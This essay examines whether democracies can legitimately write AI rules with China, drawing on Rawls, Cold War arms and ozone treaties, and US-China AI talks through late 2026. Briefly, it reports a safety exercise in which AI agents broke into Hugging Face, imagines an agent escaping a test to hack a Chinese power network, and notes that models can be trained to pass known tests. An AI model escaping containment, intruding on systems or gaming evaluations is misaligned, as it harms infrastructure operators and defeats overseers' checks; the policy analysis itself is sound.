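John Rawls, the American philosopher best known for *A Theory of Justice*, asked how liberal countries should treat non-liberal ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, he thought legitimacy requires less than justice, so an unjust institution may still be legitimate. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he extended this tolerant approach to foreign policy.

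Rawls divided societies into several kinds, including liberal peoples, who have constitutional democracies, and decent hierarchical peoples, who do not. Decent hierarchical peoples are peaceful and respect basic human rights, including some freedom of religion. Their law follows an idea of the common good that officials sincerely believe in. Their government consults the different groups in society, and it must allow dissent and answer dissenters seriously. Rawls's example was an invented Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims could hold high office but other religions flourished.

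Rawls's outlaw states refuse to follow reasonable rules of international conduct. They start wars to advance their interests or violate the human rights of their own people. He also described benevolent absolutisms, which respect most human rights but give their people no meaningful political role, and burdened societies, which are too poor or disorganized to govern themselves well.

Rawls looked for fair rules among peoples by imagining representatives who do not know how large, rich or powerful their own people is. He thought the representatives of liberal and decent peoples would choose the same principles, including keeping treaties, respecting one another's independence and honouring human rights. He concluded that a liberal people should tolerate a decent one, which for him meant both accepting it as an equal member of international society and not using sanctions to make it liberal.

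The Soviet Union did not fit Rawls's description of a decent people during the treaty years. It invaded Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, imprisoned dissidents, persecuted religious believers and prevented most people from leaving. Gorbachev relaxed much of this in the late 1980s, but the test ban, the NPT, the BWC and the ABM Treaty all came earlier.

China is somewhat harder to classify. It has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it has let far more of its people travel and emigrate than the Soviet Union did. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference includes representatives of minor parties, ethnic groups and religions, which looks a little like Rawls's system of consultation. However, the Communist Party controls who takes part. Rawls also requires officials to answer dissent seriously, but in 2009 a Chinese court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo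 to 11 years in prison after he helped draft a call for constitutional government. Pavel notes widespread allegations of crimes against humanity targeting the Uighurs in Xinjiang. China therefore seems to fail Rawls's test of decency, and the allegations, if true, would mean it is not a benevolent absolutism either.

On this reading, democracies did not owe either government toleration in Rawls's sense, but they could still make a truce based on their interests, which Rawls called a modus vivendi. He compared it to that between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, many of whom put up with each other only because neither side could win. The parties keep the truce while the balance of power makes it worthwhile, and either may abandon it when the balance changes.

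The ABM Treaty, under which each side accepted its own vulnerability, looks very much like a truce. The democracy, the United States, ended it in 2002, after the balance of power had shifted and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Jackson's trade amendment showed that American politicians did not think signing obliged them to treat the Soviet system as an acceptable alternative to their own.

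The Montreal Protocol has lasted through a larger change in power. China stayed and accepted new limits as its economy and chemical industry grew. Rawls thought that people who begin with a truce may gradually come to value its rules for their own sake. China's conduct fits this, but the protocol also gave it money and access to markets, so self-interest alone might explain why it stayed.

Tesón and other liberal critics have complained that Rawls was too generous to undemocratic governments. They objected mainly to his proposal to accept what he called "decent" peoples as equals. A critic can reject that proposal and still support a truce with a well-armed dictatorship, because agreeing to a truce implies nothing about how well the dictatorship governs.

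### A concert or league of democracies

In 2006 and 2007 several Americans proposed an organization of democracies. Woodrow Wilson had suggested something similar in April 1917, when he asked Congress to declare war on Germany. He said lasting peace needed a partnership of democracies because no autocratic government "could be trusted to keep faith within it", which is a version of the cheating objection.

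The later proposals dealt more with the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto action over mass killing in places such as Darfur. In September 2006 the Princeton Project on National Security, which John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter directed, proposed a Concert of Democracies. Its members would first try to reform the United Nations. If they failed, the concert could approve the use of force by a large majority. In *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007), Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay argued for a concert with its own secretariat and regular summits. In May 2007 Senator John McCain, then a presidential candidate, called for a League of Democracies that could act when the United Nations did not.

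The philosophical case for these bodies resembles Buchanan's argument. An unelected government's refusal should not make a decision illegitimate if its consent cannot make one legitimate. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane likewise questioned whether the Security Council alone should decide on military intervention, and looked for ways to supplement it.

Critics answered that democracies do not form a natural bloc. They had split over the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and India, the largest of them, had rejected the NPT with arguments much like those of Brazil's generals. The critics added that a league of democracies might make Russia and China less willing to cooperate on nuclear weapons and climate change, which no group of democracies could address without them.

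A club of democracies can decide what its members will do about Darfur, but limiting Russian missiles requires Russia's agreement. The main proposals for such a club did not ask democracies to give up treaties with the countries it would exclude. In a speech in Denver in May 2008, McCain called for a new arms control agreement with Russia and a dialogue with China on nuclear issues.

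## 2023 to December 2026: AI talks and agreements that include China

Since 2023 China has joined democracies in several statements on artificial intelligence, but none is a treaty. They contain no limits that an inspector could check, and no legislature had to approve them. The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024. European governments drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries, and China took no part.

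| Date | Text | Who agreed to it | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, China among them, and the European Union | Identify shared risks, support safety research and meet again |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution drafted by the United States | General Assembly, without a vote | Encourage safe and trustworthy AI (not binding) |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution drafted by China | General Assembly, without a vote | Help poorer countries develop and use AI (not binding) |
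| 16 November 2024 | Statements after a meeting in Lima | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control |
| 26 August 2025 | UN resolution on a scientific panel and a dialogue | General Assembly, without a vote | Commission yearly reports and hold yearly discussions |
| September 2026 | Outcomes of the Washington summit | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents |

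### Britain's invitation to Beijing

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of the most capable AI models. He invited China, which sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. In the summit's declaration, the governments recognized that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country, so a government could endorse the text without changing its laws.

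On the second day, a smaller, mostly democratic group including the United States, Japan and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies on a plan for testing new models before and after release. China had helped describe the danger but took no part in this more practical agreement.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control, and that it should not be expected to keep an agreement made at the summit because it cared so little for international law. The first argument comes closer to an objection to Chinese authorship, since a government that wants AI for surveillance might write rules to suit itself. The second is the cheating objection. Truss objected before the declaration was public, so she cannot have been objecting to its wording.

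Sunak replied that he knew some people wanted to exclude China, but that no serious strategy for AI could ignore one of the leading AI powers. Western governments had reasoned similarly in 1990, when they wanted China to join the Montreal Protocol because the CFCs in its refrigerators could undermine efforts to protect the ozone layer.

China endorsed some later summit statements but not others. It attended the Seoul meeting of May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI made voluntary safety commitments alongside American and European firms. In Paris in February 2025, China endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration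 with China 15 months earlier, so Chinese participation does not explain its refusal. The United States and China both endorsed another voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Geneva, New York and Lima in 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

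The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations. The American resolution of March 2024 called on countries to make AI safe and trustworthy, and not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution of July focused on training, technology and finance for developing countries. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which supported Beijing's case against American controls on computer chips. Neither resolution covers military uses.

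The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. This suggests that American officials did not think Chinese drafting made an international text illegitimate, since they could have objected in July 2024 or declined to co-sponsor. But co-sponsoring a nonbinding text commits a country to very little, so this is weak evidence about how they would treat a Chinese draft with real obligations.

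Biden and Xi made that year's most specific promise when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment would rule out launching nuclear missiles on the recommendation of software alone, but would still allow AI to detect an attack or advise the person deciding. Both governments published it in their own accounts of the meeting, but they set up no way to check it.

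China had recently refused to make a similar promise in a larger group. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons. China attended the meeting but did not endorse the document. It may have disliked other parts of the text, or preferred to make such a commitment directly to the United States, whose missiles concerned it most.

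### The UN panel and the American vote against it

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, both permanent. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. The summaries may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is for governments, companies and other groups, and the Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments do not have to follow the panel's findings or accept proposals made in the dialogue.

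In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump has also rejected global control of AI at the United Nations. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members included two Americans and two Chinese.

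Unlike the United States, China wants the UN to lead AI governance. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calling the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. According to Asia Times (2026), China also built its own network of AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

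### The September 2026 summit

Trump opposed global governance but still negotiated with Xi. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the United States and China would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the two countries' trade talks, took charge of the dialogue. They met in New York on 20 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

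Bessent wanted the two sides to agree first on the main dangers. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he names uncontrollable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and attacks by criminals or other groups outside government. He had in mind a safety exercise in July, during which hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

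On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump, asking him to go beyond talks and seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their demand for "technological verification" of whatever the two governments agreed. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

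The senators took American-Soviet arms control as their model, pointing out that Washington and Moscow had reached agreements, and ways to verify them, despite their differences. They knew that cheating might be a problem, and wrote that they were uncertain how consistently China applied its own rules on testing and registering AI. They proposed working out technical checks while Congress and American companies strengthened safeguards at home without waiting for Beijing. They did not treat the Chinese political system as a reason to avoid a joint text. On 18 September House Democrats, including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera of California, had also asked for sustained talks with China on AI safety.

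The senators did not get such an agreement. Before the summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same way, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The two governments described the outcome in nearly identical terms:

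| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

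The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement used only "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes AI sound fake, though researchers usually reserve the term for a future system far more capable than people.

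Neither government promised to restrict AI models, test them or share technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. Trump said afterwards that he would not put "brakes" on American AI.

### How an incident channel might work

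Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on a threshold for informing each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

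Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a power company's network in Guangdong. The developer would report it to an American agency, which would warn its Chinese counterpart if the incident met the threshold. Engineers in Guangdong could then shut out the agent, and Chinese leaders would be less likely to mistake the intrusion for an attack ordered by Washington. The warning would fail if the company concealed the incident or officials feared revealing too much about how the agent got in.

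Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, expected the channel to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

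Such a channel requires less trust than a ban because neither country gives up a capability by listening, and each can still investigate reports itself. A false report could do harm, however, and the channel would do little against a government that wanted to hide its own attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship allowed.

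Both governments hoped for somewhat more. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that they discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

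### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States led a group of governments in issuing the San Francisco Declaration. China responded by criticizing attempts to draw ideological lines.

The signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, hereditary monarchies whose voters cannot remove their rulers. Both had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, in January, so Washington was not separating democracies from other countries. A rule that only elected governments should write statements on AI would have excluded the two Gulf states as well.

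China's complaint about ideology is therefore only partly convincing. The United States may object to communist rule in particular, but it has simpler reasons to prefer the Gulf monarchies, which have money and energy for data centres and are not competing with it for military leadership. The Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did China, which shows that a government can join both kinds of group.

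### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day they issued the nuclear declaration with Vladimir Putin. The next day, Bessent described Trump and Xi's agreement on AI in a television interview. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters story.

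These two phrases could lead to different rules. Suppose a commander orders an attack by 200 drones and lets software choose their targets. If people must be involved in every military decision, somebody has to approve the targets. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, the commander's order is enough. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who has three seconds to press a button.

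The official Chinese account was narrower. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article mentions no agreement on military decisions. The Shenzhen pledge seems to cover much more than the Lima commitment of 2024, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is known largely from one American official's account, whereas both governments published the Lima commitment. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the Shenzhen pledge would work.

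The two countries kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department took new steps to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. He also argued that America's technological lead was its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

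In September, the Chinese Commerce Ministry promised that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 21 November, the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had settled on 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

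### Who objects, and on what ground

Critics who expect China to cheat are the easiest to find. They include Truss and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who called a safety treaty "fanciful" in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He thought each country would be tempted to break out of an agreement because a short lead in AI could bring decisive military power. This concern would apply to any strong rival, but he also wanted the United States and other democracies to stay ahead because he feared a world controlled by the Chinese Communist Party.

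American officials have come closest to objecting to joint authorship when speaking about international organizations. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended countering Chinese influence in bodies that set AI standards, and said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. When the United States voted against the UN panel in February 2026, its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

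This complaint is about authorship, since it would disappear if only democracies belonged to these bodies. But both statements also concern what China might put into the rules, and a standard that made surveillance easier would be bad even if a California company had proposed it. Lovelace also argued that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI, an objection that could apply even if every member were a democracy. The same administration negotiated directly with Beijing a few months later. It seems to worry more about losing control of the rules, or being outvoted on them, than about having a Chinese co-author.

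At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that working with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was talking mainly about buying their technology. Signing a declaration with China does not make a country dependent on a Chinese supplier, as running its telephone network on Chinese equipment may do for decades.

Chuck Schumer raised the recognition objection to Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin, but on AI he pressed Trump to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He could also support a treaty without contradicting himself, just as American governments limited technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it over missiles.

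The authorization objection, that the Communist Party has no right to make promises for the Chinese people, has played little part in these debates, perhaps because the texts require so little of anyone. Exiles have more reason to worry about how the party uses AI within China, which none of the American-Chinese commitments restricts. A promise to keep humans in control also does little to protect dissidents from police officers who use AI.

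Much of the American resistance fits none of the five objections. Trump opposed new restrictions because he thought they would make the United States lose its lead. He could have refused an agreement with Japan for the same reason if Japan were the nearest competitor.

Some people worry instead that Washington and Beijing will decide for everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that a handful of countries should not determine the future of AI. The 17 senators gave this worry some support when they wrote that American and Chinese guardrails "will serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide". They were arguing for moving quickly, but a diplomat from India or Brazil might read the sentence as a warning. In September, a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue with Washington meant that China had changed its mind about the UN. He answered that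 China would pursue both the dialogue and its work through the UN.

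## How far the treaty record applies to joint AI rules

People who want an AI agreement with China often point to the Cold War. Seventeen senators did so in their letter to President Trump in September 2026. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger made the same comparison on his blog, Continuations, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had not trusted each other either. They were answering the cheating objection. The same history might also answer someone who thinks that free people owe nothing to rules the Chinese Communist Party helped to write. That argument would run:

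1. Democracies wrote important treaties on weapons and the ozone layer with one-party states.
2. People accepted those treaties, and almost nobody rejected them because of who wrote them.
3. If almost nobody rejects a treaty because of its authorship, its authorship does not make it illegitimate.
4. AI rules written with China would resemble those treaties in the ways that matter.
5. Therefore, joint AI rules would be legitimate.

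Democracies have written safety and arms treaties with one-party states, and the Soviet Union was often more than a junior partner. The final text of the Biological Weapons Convention came from a Soviet redraft, and the Soviet Union could block any sentence of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The evidence that people accepted the treaties is weaker, because most of it comes from officials and legislators in democracies. Pollsters seldom asked about authorship, and Soviet citizens who disliked a treaty could not safely organize against it. Chinese citizens could not freely campaign against an AI agreement today, so their silence would be little evidence that they accepted it.

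A lack of protest also does not show that a treaty is justified. People may stay silent because an objection has not occurred to them, or because they have a stronger one. A senator who believed the Soviet Union was hiding hundreds of missiles could oppose the INF Treaty for that reason, without asking whether the Soviets should have helped write it. People also accept rules that wrong others. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa without inviting any African ruler. Even if no European had objected, that would not have justified the rules to Africans.

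Cold War critics rarely objected to Soviet authorship, and this is still useful evidence about whether people saw the treaties as legitimate. Opponents as determined as Jesse Helms would probably have raised the objection more often if they had expected it to win votes. But to show that the treaties deserved acceptance, a defender has to give other reasons, such as the fallout the treaties prevented or each country's freedom to withdraw.

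Even if every premise were true, the argument would not prove that joint AI rules are legitimate, because they could be illegitimate for another reason, such as unfairness to countries that had no say in them. The treaties support a narrower conclusion. If a one-party state's help always makes a text illegitimate, then the Kigali Amendment, which China helped to negotiate and many democracies freely ratified, is illegitimate too. A critic who finds that absurd cannot object to authorship alone and has to explain what makes AI different.

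### The treaties that nobody wrote

Existing treaties are a poor sample of what democracies and one-party states might have wanted to regulate, because these governments agree most easily where their political differences matter least. American and Soviet officials, for example, could hold opposite views about elections and still both want less radioactive strontium in children's milk.

Suppose negotiators consider 100 subjects. On 20 of them, the two political systems hardly affect what each side wants, and the negotiators conclude 15 treaties. On the other 80, the systems matter a great deal, and the negotiators conclude only one. A historian who studies the 16 treaties will learn almost nothing about the 80 harder subjects. She may decide that a partner's political system rarely causes trouble, because it did so in only one of the treaties she studied.

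Satellite television was one of the harder subjects, and much harder to settle than a limit on missile defences. In August 1972, less than three months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union proposed a convention requiring broadcasters to get the receiving country's government to consent before they transmitted by satellite directly to homes there. The United States saw this as a threat to the free flow of information, and in November it cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution calling for rules on such broadcasts. No treaty followed, but in 1982 the Assembly adopted nonbinding principles by 107 votes to 13, with the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan among the opponents. Democracies were divided on the issue, as Canada and Sweden had also favoured some form of consent.

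Aditya Sinha finds a similar pattern in the 1963 test ban, which he says "banned only what could be seen" (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express).

Governments tended to avoid hard subjects, but not always. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention although a closed society could easily hide a violation, and the Soviet Union then hid its Biopreparat weapons program. The same tendency will affect AI rules. Washington and Beijing will probably agree first on dangers that both fear for much the same reasons. The old treaties are a fairly good guide to those agreements, but a poor guide to an agreement on what AI systems may say about politics.

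### Companies, software and speech

Researchers disagree about how useful nuclear history is for writing AI rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for military AI, since even enemies can both gain from avoiding a war. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control is ill suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can match people at most intellectual work. Both could be right, because military targeting software is a much narrower subject than a technology the whole economy uses.

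The Cold War arms treaties mostly limited weapons that governments owned. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and an AI rule might restrict what they train or release. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the rivalry over it is a contest for inputs such as chips, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to handle.

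Treaties have reached private companies before. The Montreal Protocol ended CFC production at commercial factories, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit commercial chemical plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency also tracks uranium and plutonium, which are inputs with civilian uses. Copying is a harder problem, because somebody can duplicate a finished AI model in minutes and send it abroad, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium.

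Rules about speech have no good parallel in the arms or ozone treaties. China's 2023 regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and China Books Review's *Before parity* describes the government's demands for ideological conformity in AI as strict. If a joint standard required developers to block answers that "endanger social stability", American negotiators might mean bomb-making instructions, while Chinese officials could also apply the phrase to questions about the Tiananmen killings. A Chinese company could then advertise a censored model as meeting an international safety standard, and other governments could use the standard to justify their own censorship. A standard for recognizing faces in crowds could make surveillance look respectable in the same way.

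Americans would have some protection whoever wrote the standard, but Chinese users have no comparable protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Justice Hugo Black wrote in the Supreme Court's lead opinion that no treaty can free the US government from the limits of the Constitution.

The worry about censorship is mainly an objection to a rule's content, but when the wording is vague, a government's political system is evidence of how its officials will interpret it. Negotiators can reduce the risk of censorship by listing specific harms. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons. A rule about such requests could make Chinese models safer without affecting political speech.

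### Inspectors in data centres

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but Sinha points out that a data centre training a more powerful AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. To enforce a limit on training, governments might need inspectors or monitoring devices inside buildings that also hold trade secrets, customers' data and military work. China might resist this, and so might the United States, which rejected the BWC protocol partly to protect companies' secrets.

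Simpler limits would need less access. Wenger suggests that even a rough agreement to limit new computing capacity would considerably delay the most dangerous advances. Satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that large data centres need, so inspectors abroad could watch for new centres much as they once watched for missile silos. Such a limit would also hold back harmless uses of AI, and developers could partly escape it by using their existing chips more efficiently. Governments could perhaps count the chips entering a data centre without seeing what those chips compute, much as American inspectors monitored the gates at Votkinsk.

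*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that when researchers consider full verification unworkable, they look to milder Cold War practices, such as information exchanges and contacts among experts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances and prepare ways to verify them.

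A closed political system would still make violations harder to detect. An employee in California who discovers a secret training run can tell a journalist or a senator, but one in Shanghai risks prison for doing so. Solzhenitsyn made much the same complaint about Soviet promises in 1975, and better monitoring equipment would only partly solve the problem.

### Power over other countries

A mutual limit bars each government from specified actions. A standing agency with the power to license AI models would keep making new decisions, including some its founders would not have accepted. The closest existing arrangement is majority voting on chemical limits under the Montreal Protocol, but an agency that decides which software people may use would have a much wider reach.

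Third countries could also face another set of rules written by two powers. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns from New Delhi that countries outside the American-Chinese contest could have less influence over AI rules. Sinha adds that every measure in the current American proposals for slowing China would also slow India. He argues that if every advanced model needed a certificate, the companies leading when the rule began would tend to stay ahead. The NPT similarly favoured countries that had tested a bomb before 1967.

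This great-power objection does not depend on China's political system. Other governments can also win changes, as Mexico and Sweden did in the NPT, but they had less success getting the nuclear powers to give up their privileges.

### Five possible rules

| Possible rule | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| People control nuclear launches | Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement on nuclear war | Foreigners cannot inspect launch software |
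| Governments report AI incidents to each other | American-Soviet agreement of 1971 on reporting nuclear accidents | A company may know about an incident before its government does |
| Both countries use the same tests before a model's release | The Montreal Protocol's common method of measuring chemicals | Developers can train a model to pass a known test |
| Both countries set standards for what models may say | The Soviet proposal of 1972 on satellite television, which failed | Models also write and answer questions |
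| An international agency licenses powerful models | The American proposal of 1946 for an atomic authority, which failed | Private companies own the technology |

The treaty record applies best to a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Such a promise covers weapons that governments already own and does not restrict companies or speakers. It is hard to verify, but each government has a reason to keep it even if it expects the other side to cheat, because a government that let software launch its missiles would risk its own destruction through a false alarm.

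A channel for reporting AI incidents also has good precedents. In the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later it joined the United States and other countries in adopting a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The Soviet record of concealment was a reason to include the Soviet Union in writing the convention. AI incidents may be harder for neighbouring countries to detect than radiation, so a reporting duty would depend more on honest officials.

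Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must test whether a model will help someone to culture a dangerous virus. Each country would run the test itself and decide what to do about a failure, so neither would give the other much authority. The negotiators would have to keep the test from becoming a guide for terrorists. Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, so American scientists could check some results independently in their own laboratories, much as scientists in South Korea and Japan measured CFC-11 drifting from China. They could not do this with a model that a company does not release.

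The treaty record gives very little support for joint standards on political content, because the two governments want opposite things. They might still agree on narrower subjects, such as sexual images of children. An American could object to a broader standard because the Communist Party had helped define "harmful" speech, and that objection would be stronger than any made by Cold War critics of joint authorship.

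In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. No country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs banned first and refused to submit its industry to a body in which the United States and its friends would have a majority. Today either Washington or Beijing could likewise refuse an AI licensing agency for fear that the other side would control the rules. The authorization objection is also more serious for such an agency than for a test ban, because an unelected government would have a continuing say in what people in other countries may build.

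### Democracies first

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known recent case for starting with democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and fears that dictatorships could use it to make repression permanent. He wants democracies to form a coalition with common safety rules, share chips within it and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries with different political systems could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

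This plan avoids several problems with joint rules. Democracies could write standards on speech and surveillance without compromising with a government that censors. Their courts and newspapers would help expose violations, and a secure lead over China would let them slow down without fear of being overtaken.

China could accede to the coalition's rules, as it did to the NPT, but it would not write them. The Montreal Protocol is a less encouraging precedent for Amodei. Its members also restricted trade with outsiders, yet China joined only after the members had bargained with it over money and technology. Amodei's coalition would also require members to reject AI-powered repression, which the Communist Party could hardly do without changing how it governs. Chinese leaders might therefore see the coalition's restrictions as permanent.

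Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape "the rules and norms" for it. This is close to an authorship objection, because it treats the rule-writers' political system as important. But Amodei wants to negotiate with Beijing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He added that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

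According to Sinha, Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei's model for this is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited long-range missiles. The comparison partly holds, because SALT let two rivals slow an arms race without trusting each other or giving up their main weapons. But Sinha objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way countries count missiles by satellite. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs such as computing power may be "gameable". Both countries also gamed the SALT caps on launchers by putting more warheads on each missile.

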